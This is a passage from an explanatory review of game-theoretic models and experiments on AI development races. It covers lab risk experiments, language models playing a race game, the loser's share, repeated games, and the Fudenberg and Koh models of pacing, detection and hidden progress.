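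The table shows expected earnings when players stick to one choice throughout. It also compares the share of UNSAFE choices in equilibrium with the share in people's actual choices from the second round onwards. The equilibrium comes from a simplified version of the game with four strategies: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with SAFE and the other with UNSAFE.

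| Maximum risk | Both always SAFE | Both always UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | UNSAFE choices in equilibrium | UNSAFE choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 0% | 56% |

At 60% and 90%, two players who always chose SAFE would do much better than two who always chose UNSAFE. Always choosing SAFE is still not an equilibrium, because a rival can choose UNSAFE once and win by half a step at little risk. At 90%, starting with SAFE and then copying the rival is the only one of the four strategies that is an equilibrium when both players use it.

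Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the UNSAFE shares were almost identical. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict how often they chose UNSAFE. They measured these attitudes by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but the gamble picked did not predict UNSAFE choices.

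The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results. People chose UNSAFE more often in this condition than in the other two, a statistically significant difference. (One figure's caption states the reverse, but the table of averages shows 64% against 56%.) However, participants in the 10% condition played months later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. The difference was no longer significant once the regressions controlled for nationality and other characteristics. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk.

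The best-known findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The strongest is that people responded to their rival. In a regression that also included race position and first-round choices, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. This link was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the planned regression, which allowed each pair its own general tendency towards UNSAFE. Without that allowance, two players who are both inclined to choose UNSAFE may look as if they are reacting to each other.

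The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. Players who were behind were more likely to choose UNSAFE, but only if their own last move had been SAFE. This result is barely significant when the regression includes first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it leaves them out (p = 0.113). If their last move had been UNSAFE, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE again. Since UNSAFE moves are how players get ahead, it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it.

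People who chose UNSAFE in the first round also tended to choose it later, though this link was only marginally significant in the fullest regression. Even that regression explains very little of the variation in people's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations don't show the effect of one move on the next. A new experiment that assigned leads at random could test the title's claim properly.

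### Language models as players

In August 2026 a larger team that included both of them had language models play the same game (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). The team first tested whether a model could follow the game by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and made no errors reading single-round payoffs from the table. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race from earlier moves only 37% of the time, updated the state after a new move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time.

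A model can describe a game accurately and still lose track of it, so its moves may not be strategic choices. When the team renamed the two options P and Q, the model's behaviour across different background stories depended on which letter stood for SAFE. A player who understood the game would have ignored the letters. The team ran the comprehension test only on this model, so the test doesn't show whether newer and larger models have the same weakness.

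They then compared seven newer models with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its pattern of moves differed from people's. When they grouped all the players by their sequences of moves, people appeared in all eleven groups, while most models appeared in only a few.

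Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. At those two levels it was much closer to the equilibrium than people were. Telling a model that it was running a risk-loving company instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of UNSAFE choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk had predicted almost nothing.

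Results from other games vary just as much. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 written scenarios, including arms races, with the payoffs of standard games. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus made the choice best for both players together 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. A researcher who used language models in place of people could get nearly any result by changing the model or its instructions. The results could matter directly if companies or governments let such models make decisions for them, but they are poor evidence about how executives would behave.

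### Which findings apply to AI developers

The stakes are the most obvious difference between the laboratory and a real race. A bad decision cost a student a dollar or two, while AI companies spend billions and their leaders can take months over a choice. Higher stakes and more time should reduce careless mistakes, but they might not reduce the wish to beat a rival, which could easily be stronger in people who have staked their careers on winning.

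The students in the all-pay auctions learned by losing money ten times in a row, and most of those in the large groups learned to stay out. AI companies have plenty of practice at releasing products but none at reaching AGI, so they may be more like the students in the early rounds, when overbidding was worst.

The danger in the race experiment also differed from the danger in an AI race. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who caused it, and coming second was completely safe. In the four-strategy version, copying the rival pays off at high risk partly because it can leave a player half a step behind, where no setback can happen. An AI catastrophe would harm the losers too, so coming second would offer no protection. This would remove one reason for restraint, but it would also give each side more reason to want its rival to be careful.

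Companies and governments act as groups, and experiments on groups give mixed results. Sheremeta and Zhang (2010), in *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?*, found that groups who agreed on a single bid after discussion bid 25% less than individuals. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010), each group member decided separately how much to contribute. Groups spent much more than individuals, and more again when members could punish one another for contributing too little. A board that debates its strategy resembles the first design, while rival agencies or research teams that each push their own project are closer to the second.

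If developers do behave like the subjects, the RAND model from earlier gives an idea of how far off an equilibrium prediction could be. With the model's sample values, the prisoner's dilemma ends once the shared cost of acceleration, c, exceeds 24. If each country also values being first for its own sake, at 30 points, the threshold rises to 33. At a c of 30, a country that would have held back alongside its rival now races whatever the rival does.

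Concern with relative standing has a larger effect, because a harm that hits both sides equally does little to change who is ahead. If each country subtracts a fraction s of its rival's payoff from its own, the threshold becomes 24(1 + s)/(1 − s), which is 40 when s is a quarter and 72 when s is a half. A country that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival would accelerate no matter how bad the shared catastrophe was. With either motive, the standard model underestimates how much danger it takes to make a country hold back.

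The race experiment suggests a different error in the models. When the equilibrium was for everyone to choose UNSAFE, people chose SAFE about 40% of the time, and when it was for everyone to choose SAFE, they chose UNSAFE more than half the time. If real developers behave this way, models exaggerate how much developers will race when racing is the equilibrium and how safe they will be when safety is the equilibrium. The second error is more dangerous for policy, because a penalty just large enough to make safety the equilibrium in a model could still leave many developers choosing unsafe development.

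## One prize for the winner, or gains spread over many

In the baseline game, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. But a developer that comes second might still sell products, copy the technology or benefit from medicines that its rival's AI discovered. The loser's share, the fraction of the winner's prize that the runner-up receives, can change which game the developers are playing.

### Why a tiny lead can decide everything

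The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* shows how a race can reduce safety in small steps. In its model, two developers with equal resources each divide them between safety and capabilities (making the AI more powerful). The developer that spends more on capabilities always wins, and the more it spent on safety, the more likely its AI is to be safe.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and the chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of its resources spent on safety. If both spend 70% on safety, each wins half the time and expects 35. If one moves a percentage point from safety to capabilities, it always wins and expects 69. Its rival then does best by dropping to 68%. Each gains by undercutting the other in this way until both spend only 2% on safety and expect 1 each.

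Developers cut safety because a developer's payoff jumps when it moves even slightly ahead of its rival. Sharing the prize doesn't help much while that jump remains. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 90, two level developers that each have a 70% chance of building a safe AI expect 66.5 each, but one that lowers its chance to 69% wins the race and expects 69. The cutting stops only when the chance of a safe AI is down to 20%.

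The post therefore removes the cliff by letting the slower developer get lucky. Shifting resources from safety to capabilities then pays only if

(relative fall in the chance of a safe AI) / (relative rise in the chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

Suppose a shift raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative rise of 2%, and lowers its chance of building a safe AI from 90% to 89%, a relative fall of 1.1%. The left side is then 0.56. If the rival is equally likely to build a safe AI, the shift benefits the developer only when the loser's share is below 0.44. If the rival is half as likely to, that limit rises to 0.89, because losing to a less careful rival is worth less.

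Even a developer that doesn't mind who wins can have reason to hurry. In one of the post's examples, a developer's chance of winning rises steadily to one half as it becomes as careless as its reckless rival. After correction of an algebra mistake that a reader found, the example implies that the developer should start cutting safety if its chance of winning is below 25%, however reckless the rival is.

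In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, used the cliff to explain a puzzling result in the racing-to-the-precipice model: teams become less safe when they know more about each other's capabilities. With full information, the leading team cuts just enough safety to be sure of beating the second, which can be a lot if they are close. Uncertainty makes the cliff less sharp. Shah thinks such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody knows who will win and a company that isn't first can still capture a lot of value. He mainly takes from these models qualitative conclusions that agree with his intuition in hindsight.

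The baseline game is already fairly smooth, since a fast developer beats a careful one only 80% of the time. If that figure were 60%, a developer facing a careful rival would earn 42 by going fast and 45 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it would earn 35 by going fast and 36 by being careful. Being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, even if the loser got nothing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the figure is above about 64%.

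### How much the runner-up must get

Now let the loser's share be s, so that the loser gets 100s if no catastrophe happens. With the original 80% figure, the payoffs become:

- Both careful: 45 + 45s each.
- Both fast: 35 + 35s each.
- One fast, one careful: 56 + 18s for the fast developer and 18 + 56s for the careful one.

Careful is the better choice against a careful rival when 45 + 45s > 56 + 18s, or s > 11/27 (about 0.41). Against a fast rival, it is better when 18 + 56s > 35 + 35s, or s > 17/21 (about 0.81).

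| Loser's share | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 56 | 18 | 35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 | 56.25 | 60.5 | 32 | 43.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 65 | 46 | 52.5 | Stag hunt |
| 0.9 | 85.5 | 72.2 | 68.4 | 66.5 | Careful is always best |

A larger share for the loser reduces the gain from winning and gives the loser a stake in the winner's AI being safe, since a catastrophe would destroy that share. In the stag-hunt range, a developer's best choice still depends on what it expects its rival to do. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to choose either option does better with Careful only if s exceeds about 0.58.

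The thresholds are the same whether the loser's gains are extra wealth or are taken from the winner. If the two developers split a fixed prize of 100, the loser must get 29% of it to end the dilemma and 45% to make Careful the best choice in every case.

In RAND's model, the loser's share is B/A, which is 0.2 with the earlier sample values. When c is only 10, the dilemma ends once B exceeds 67. But if the share is below 1, restraint is never the best reply to an accelerating rival, because the rival has already triggered the whole shared cost. So how much sharing helps also depends on how the model treats the danger.

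### Tan's suicide region

The finance scholar David Tan has developed an extreme version of the winner-take-all argument, which he has discussed at a RAND seminar. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding whether to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I to deploy it. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a fraction S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

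- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't depend on D. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

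With sample values of I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and S = 0, which are not from the paper, the region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. If V is 50, the leader expects −10 and the follower −40, so each prefers to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D rises to 2,000, the leader expects −370 and the follower −400. Leading is still better by 30, and the region now runs from 12.5 to 512.5. Tan concludes that alarm over a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led people to change the payoffs.

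The argument leans heavily on S being near zero. With D back at 200 and V at 50, the players stop wanting to deploy first once S exceeds 0.375, which is a loser's share of 0.6. At S = 0.44, a loser's share of 0.8, the suicide region disappears altogether. Tan derives the general value, (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D), which is always below one half. An even split therefore closes the region however terrible the catastrophe is. (The paper's proof that the region exists prints a condition that does not follow from the two thresholds. The correct condition is (1 − π)D > IS / (1 − 2S), so any risk of catastrophe creates a region at S = 0, while at S = 0.4 the expected loss must exceed twice the investment.)

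Tan argues that S is near zero because AGI would let the first mover dominate its rival militarily, politically and economically. He doesn't estimate S from data, but he says the acceleration of the US and Chinese programmes in 2024 and 2025 fits his model. A writer on the AI Impacts blog points out that people can race hard even when the incentives don't reward it, just as chess champions could play furiously at an event that gave prizes only for checkers. So even if the acceleration shows that leaders believe coming second is worth nothing, it doesn't show that the belief is correct.

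Tan also assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately with an equally unsafe system. This assumption matters because in his extension, where the players differ in safety, the advantage of leading includes the term D(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>). A worse catastrophe therefore gives a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival a stronger reason to hurry. But if the rival would deploy a safer system, perhaps because it used the extra time for safety research, which improves the odds in Tan's model, the term is negative and a worse catastrophe is a reason to wait. For example, if π would be 0.9 under the rival and 0.8 under the developer, with V at 50, leading is better by 10 when D is 200 and worse by 170 when D is 2,000.

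### Is there a finish line?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reject the idea that second place is worth little. They contrast AI with the space race, which had a clear end when somebody reached the Moon. They argue that countries build up military AI capabilities with no fixed endpoint, and that a country could win for good only by using its lead to cripple its rival, through conquest, the destruction of its research or a credible threat of annihilation. On this view, modellers who set S near zero are assuming a war or a surrender.

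Their other main argument is that knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and disclosed little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train their models on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had obtained through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

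Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to factories, huge investment and manufacturing know-how, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public interfaces and hired researchers. But AI also needs advanced chips, so a country that cannot make or buy them may understand a new method and still be unable to use it at scale.

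In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a slight lead would be enough to dominate other countries. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The country behind could also steal the leader's model to catch up, or sabotage the leader to slow it down. They report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at the top level could withstand a determined operation by a powerful state.

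They therefore cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still weakly dominant in their revised table, because it does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, 1 to 0. The payoff for racing alone has to fall below 3 before restraint does better against a restrained rival.

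The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through their economies rather than by inventing it first. A 2023 paper by Ding and Allan Dafoe, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues from the history of earlier technologies that AI advances are unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. If Ding is right, the country that reaches AGI second could end up with the larger payoff. A model that stops when somebody reaches AGI leaves out the spread of the technology, the stage at which countries would win or lose.

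Rivals could also raise the loser's share on purpose. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. But a winner with total dominance could ignore the agreement, and that is when it would be most needed. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries while the laggard stays out of the dangerous technology. The pact partly avoids the enforcement problem because the laggard can resume racing if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

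### How long leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

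These figures exaggerate how quickly companies overtake each other because they also count one of a company's models passing another, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro passed its GPT-5 by half a point in October 2025. Some leads are also too small to measure. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, but another Epoch table shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide.

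Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also follow closely. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. The gap in 2026 averaged 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace since late 2024, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind the open models are.

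The pattern is different for countries, which are the players in RAND's and Tan's models. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of between four and 14 months. The United States has therefore kept its lead, but Chinese models have soon matched the capabilities of earlier American ones.

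Revenue is closer to a payoff than test scores are. The leading AI companies have grown at the same time, as one would expect if the loser's share were high. But a fast-growing market can support several companies for years before one pulls away, so this growth doesn't settle how the gains from AGI would be divided.

Short leads don't necessarily calm a race either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* observes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, since others soon match it, so it faces pressure to keep building better models. A commenter on the forum post made a similar objection to the argument about cliffs. He thought the bad incentives came mostly from the steady reward for having a slightly stronger AI, because money and staff go to whoever can show something profitable. Removing the single large prize at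 the end would leave those smaller rewards in place.

### If AI does the research

All these data come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI systems could improve themselves (recursive self-improvement), a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing.

Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually show diminishing returns, that chips and electricity would limit self-improvement, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems could improve themselves. They say that a lasting advantage requires exponential growth. The speed of that growth matters at least as much. If a rival follows the same path four months behind, the leader is always 26% more capable when capability doubles every year, and always sixteen times as capable when it doubles every month. The leader's relative advantage would shrink only if growth slowed down.

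Whether a sixteenfold advantage is decisive depends on what the leader can do with it before the rival catches up. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether advanced AI will produce one dominant power or several, builds its models on the time an attacker needs to develop an attack, the time a defender needs to develop a defence, and how far the defender lags behind. If the defender is four months behind and needs two months to develop a defence, an attack that takes three months to develop succeeds, but one that takes eight comes too late.

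Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that self-improvement could open a large gap, but point out that such rapid change also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI. The country in front might then not hold the advantage it raced for. This lowers the winner's expected prize but does little for the loser, who would also suffer from the loss of control.

Public scores so far show little sign of a runaway leader. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Research could still be accelerating, because a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in what a model can do. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. A company could use its best system only for its own research, stop publishing its methods and cut off the public access that makes distillation possible. Its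 lead could then grow for months without appearing in Epoch's figures.

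## One-off choices compared with repeated choices and learning

In the baseline game, each developer chooses Careful or Fast once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers release one AI system after another, watch and learn from each other, and change their plans. The baseline game includes none of this, and it leaves no room for reciprocity because neither developer has an earlier move to respond to. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that only a model that runs over time can show whether the threat of a race would stop rivals from starting one.

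### Playing the game with every generation

Suppose the two developers play the baseline game again with each new generation of models, and value a payoff in the next generation at a fraction δ of the same payoff in this one. Both follow the grim trigger strategy from RAND's repeated version, so if either moves fast once, they race in every later generation.

A developer that stays careful earns 45 in every generation. One that goes fast earns 56 once and 35 in every later generation, so it gains 11 now and loses 10 each time after that. The weights on all the later generations add up to δ / (1 − δ). Mutual care is therefore an equilibrium if

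10δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 11, which means δ ≥ 11/21 (about 0.52).

Payoffs that lead to a race when the game is played once can support lasting care when it is repeated, if the next generation counts for slightly more than half as much as this one.

The weight depends on both a developer's patience and the chance that the race continues to another generation. Suppose a developer values the next generation at 90% of this one, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the race will end first, perhaps because somebody reaches AGI. The weight is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is still enough for restraint. Once the chance of the race ending exceeds about 42%, the weight drops below 11/21 and restraint fails. As in RAND's version, restraint gets harder as developers come to believe that the finish is near. If both know which generation will be the last, restraint fails in every generation. Both will go fast in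 the last generation, so the threat of racing then can't deter either from going fast in the generation before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation.

In the calculation so far, a catastrophe caused by racing wipes out one generation's payoffs and the game continues. If it ended the game for good, a developer that went fast would also risk its own later earnings, and the threshold would fall from 0.52 to about 0.40.

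Permanent racing is a harsh punishment, and a false alarm could set it off. The developers could instead race for two generations after a breach and then return to being careful. This deters a breach if δ is at least about 0.66. Racing for only one generation is never enough, because a developer gains 11 from the breach and loses at most 10 from the punishment.

### The folk theorem and its cost

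Mutual care is only one of many equilibria in the repeated game. According to the folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published a proof, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the baseline game, a developer can guarantee itself 35 by always going fast. Very patient developers could therefore settle on any of these patterns:

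- Both are careful in every generation and average 45.
- Both are careful in one generation out of ten and average 36.
- They take turns going fast while the other is careful, and average 37.
- One goes fast in every third generation while the other is always careful, and they average about 49 and 36.

Both can still race in every generation. The chance of catastrophe per generation could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, whereas the one-off game gave a single answer of 30%. The repeated game explains how restraint is possible but doesn't predict whether it will happen. An analyst could also fit an equilibrium to almost any history after the event.

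Modellers have two main ways of narrowing the possibilities. They can consider only Markov perfect equilibria, in which players respond to the current state of the race, such as how capable each developer's AI is, and ignore who broke a promise earlier. Or they can look for results that hold in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh use both approaches in two papers published in 2026.

### When a firm can stop only once

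In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens given that it hasn't happened yet, depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. Only development is dangerous, so once both firms stop, they keep their profits without further risk.

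Suppose a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at 50%, its rival's progress makes that profit shrink at 25%, and the hazard rate rises as the technology advances. Each firm wants to continue until the hazard rate reaches 50%. But when both advance, each firm's profit grows at only 25%, so both would be better off stopping when the hazard rate reaches 25%. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition still takes them past the 25% point, but neither goes beyond the 50% point in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and would rather stop too than carry on alone.

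That limit can disappear if a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped. In one of their examples, the hazard rate is constant at 1, so a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average if the race continues. With a discount rate of 10%, a joint stop is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per unit of time, racing forever is worth 1.2 times, and stopping alone while the rival never responds is worth 0.7 times. Because a joint stop is worth so much more, a firm would stop first even if its rival took up to 15 units of time on average to notice. If detection takes longer, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both stop still exist.

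Avoiding a race is harder when firms are unsure whether they can trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm may be a reckless type that never stops, and that each firm assigns some probability to its rival being reasonable. Two reasonable firms can avoid the race by both stopping at an agreed date without waiting for proof, or by one stopping first and relying on the other to follow.

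The table uses their formulas and sample values. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being reasonable, and one unit of time is the average wait for a disaster if the race continues.

| Average time to notice a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What happens when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together is possible, and so is racing forever |
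| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Reasonable firms always race forever |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | One firm can stop first and the other follow |

In the top row, every equilibrium is a race to disaster when trust is below 6.9%. Between 6.9% and 30.1%, firms may stop together or race forever. Above 30.1%, the highest possible chance that two reasonable firms race forever falls as trust rises.

As firms get faster at detecting whether a rival has stopped, early stopping can first break down and then return. Firms stop together only if neither waits for proof that the other has stopped. Quick detection makes waiting more attractive, because a firm can carry on, check whether its rival has really stopped, and then stop with little time lost. If both firms do this, neither stops. With still faster detection, a firm that stops first can expect a reasonable rival to follow almost immediately, so stopping first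 becomes worthwhile.

The recovery in the last row is weak. Just above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that the probability of two reasonable firms racing forever is at most 90%. With instant detection at the same level of trust, the limit is about 30%. The probability is lower in some equilibria.

With the sample values, firms also need surprisingly little trust to stop together, because disaster is so close that a firm loses little by stopping alone. They can stop together even when each thinks there is a 92% chance that the other is reckless, whereas in the RAND example with c at 30, a 20% chance was enough to end restraint. The pattern in the table is more useful than its percentages.

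### When firms can change speed

An AI developer can pause and later resume, so a permanent stop is a strong assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. Safety research and institutions raise a safety threshold at a constant speed below the firms' maximum. There is no hazard until the leading firm's capability passes that threshold. The hazard then continues, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up.

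Firms that pace advance together at the speed of safety and run no risk. Suppose that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 from its own development at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 from its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the outcome falls into one of three regions:

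- **Hazard below 0.5.** The extra growth from racing is worth more to the firms than the risk costs them, so lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- **Hazard between 0.5 and 1.** Both firms would do better by pacing, but racing is an equilibrium too.
- **Hazard above 1.** Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows, a leader gains by keeping to the safety threshold for a while before racing again.

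When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. In one example where the effective hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to a firm and racing 0.345. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it should slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same.

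None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma. In the first, both firms prefer racing, although a disaster might be far worse for everyone else than for their shareholders. The second resembles a stag hunt. Pacing is an equilibrium there whenever both firms prefer it to racing, with no further condition like the 11/21 threshold, because a firm that speeds up gets an immediate response from its rival. It therefore never earns the equivalent of the 56 that a fast developer earns against a careful one.

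If capabilities start far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to the danger in the meantime. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises linearly with distance above the threshold, even safety progress at almost full speed does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

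When firms can respond to the whole history of play, the folk theorem's problem of many possible equilibria returns. Under some conditions in the middle region, firms can take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Cooperation between firms can therefore be more dangerous to the public than pacing. The model still predicts a permanent race in every equilibrium that starts with the firms level at the safety threshold, provided the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily enough.

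### Hidden progress

Developers have internal models that competitors can't see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, creates no risk and stays secret. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race unnoticed for the length of the delay and build a lead that its rival can't erase.

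In the low-hazard region, pacing fails whatever the delay, and in the high-hazard region it can survive any delay. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the same sample values, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. A firm has more reason to break the agreement when racing is less dangerous, so a shorter period of secrecy is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

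Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by hosting an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Because *Racing to Ruin* makes different assumptions, it finds that faster detection can make things worse. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms are known to be rational and that a firm that has slowed down can speed up again if its rival cheats. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival may be one that will never stop. The case for more transparency is strongest when firms can reverse their restraint and have some reason to trust each other.

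### Waiting in order to learn

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety improves at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft), each player instead has its own knowledge and can wait to gain more. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up one level each period. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

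Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. The parameter e measures the enmity between the states and is below 1, because losing is always less bad than a disaster. As a simplified example, suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, but has a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys now. Deploying is better when 0.3e > 0.2(1 − e), or e > 0.4, so the laggard deploys only if it considers losing more than 40% as bad as a disaster.

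In the full model, the race is therefore sometimes safer after the laggard catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective, catching up lets the laggard compete using a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard doesn't deploy until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous.

Improving safety can also increase the overall risk by making states less cautious. In one example with low enmity, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that deploying the most powerful version causes a disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, both states can hold back while one is ahead. If it is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, though larger cuts bring it down again.

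A one-shot game with only Careful and Fast can't produce these results, because neither choice lets a state wait and decide again with better knowledge. But Stafford and colleagues consider only Markov strategies, so states in their model can learn but can't punish a rival for breaking an agreement. They also study the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results describe races in which the players have coordinated on the safest available outcome.

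### What the players learn

Developers can learn about their rival, about the technology, or from accidents, and a model that includes one often leaves out the others.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that hears its rival has stopped learns for certain that the rival is not reckless. If the firm hears nothing, the rival may still be racing, or may have stopped without the news having arrived. Researchers have also modelled how information about capabilities affects the danger, for example Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

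In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states learn how to use the technology safely, but they know from the start how likely each version is to cause a disaster at each level of knowledge. The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers also know the hazard.

Learning from accidents is missing from all three papers, because the first disaster ends the game or the firms' profits. Stafford and Trager do include accidents that players survive. Each failure harms both states and the race continues, but the chance of another failure stays the same, and both states knew it from the start. The states don't know which discovery will produce transformative AI and end the race, but every discovery has the same chance of doing so. They therefore learn nothing from past discoveries about how close transformative AI is.

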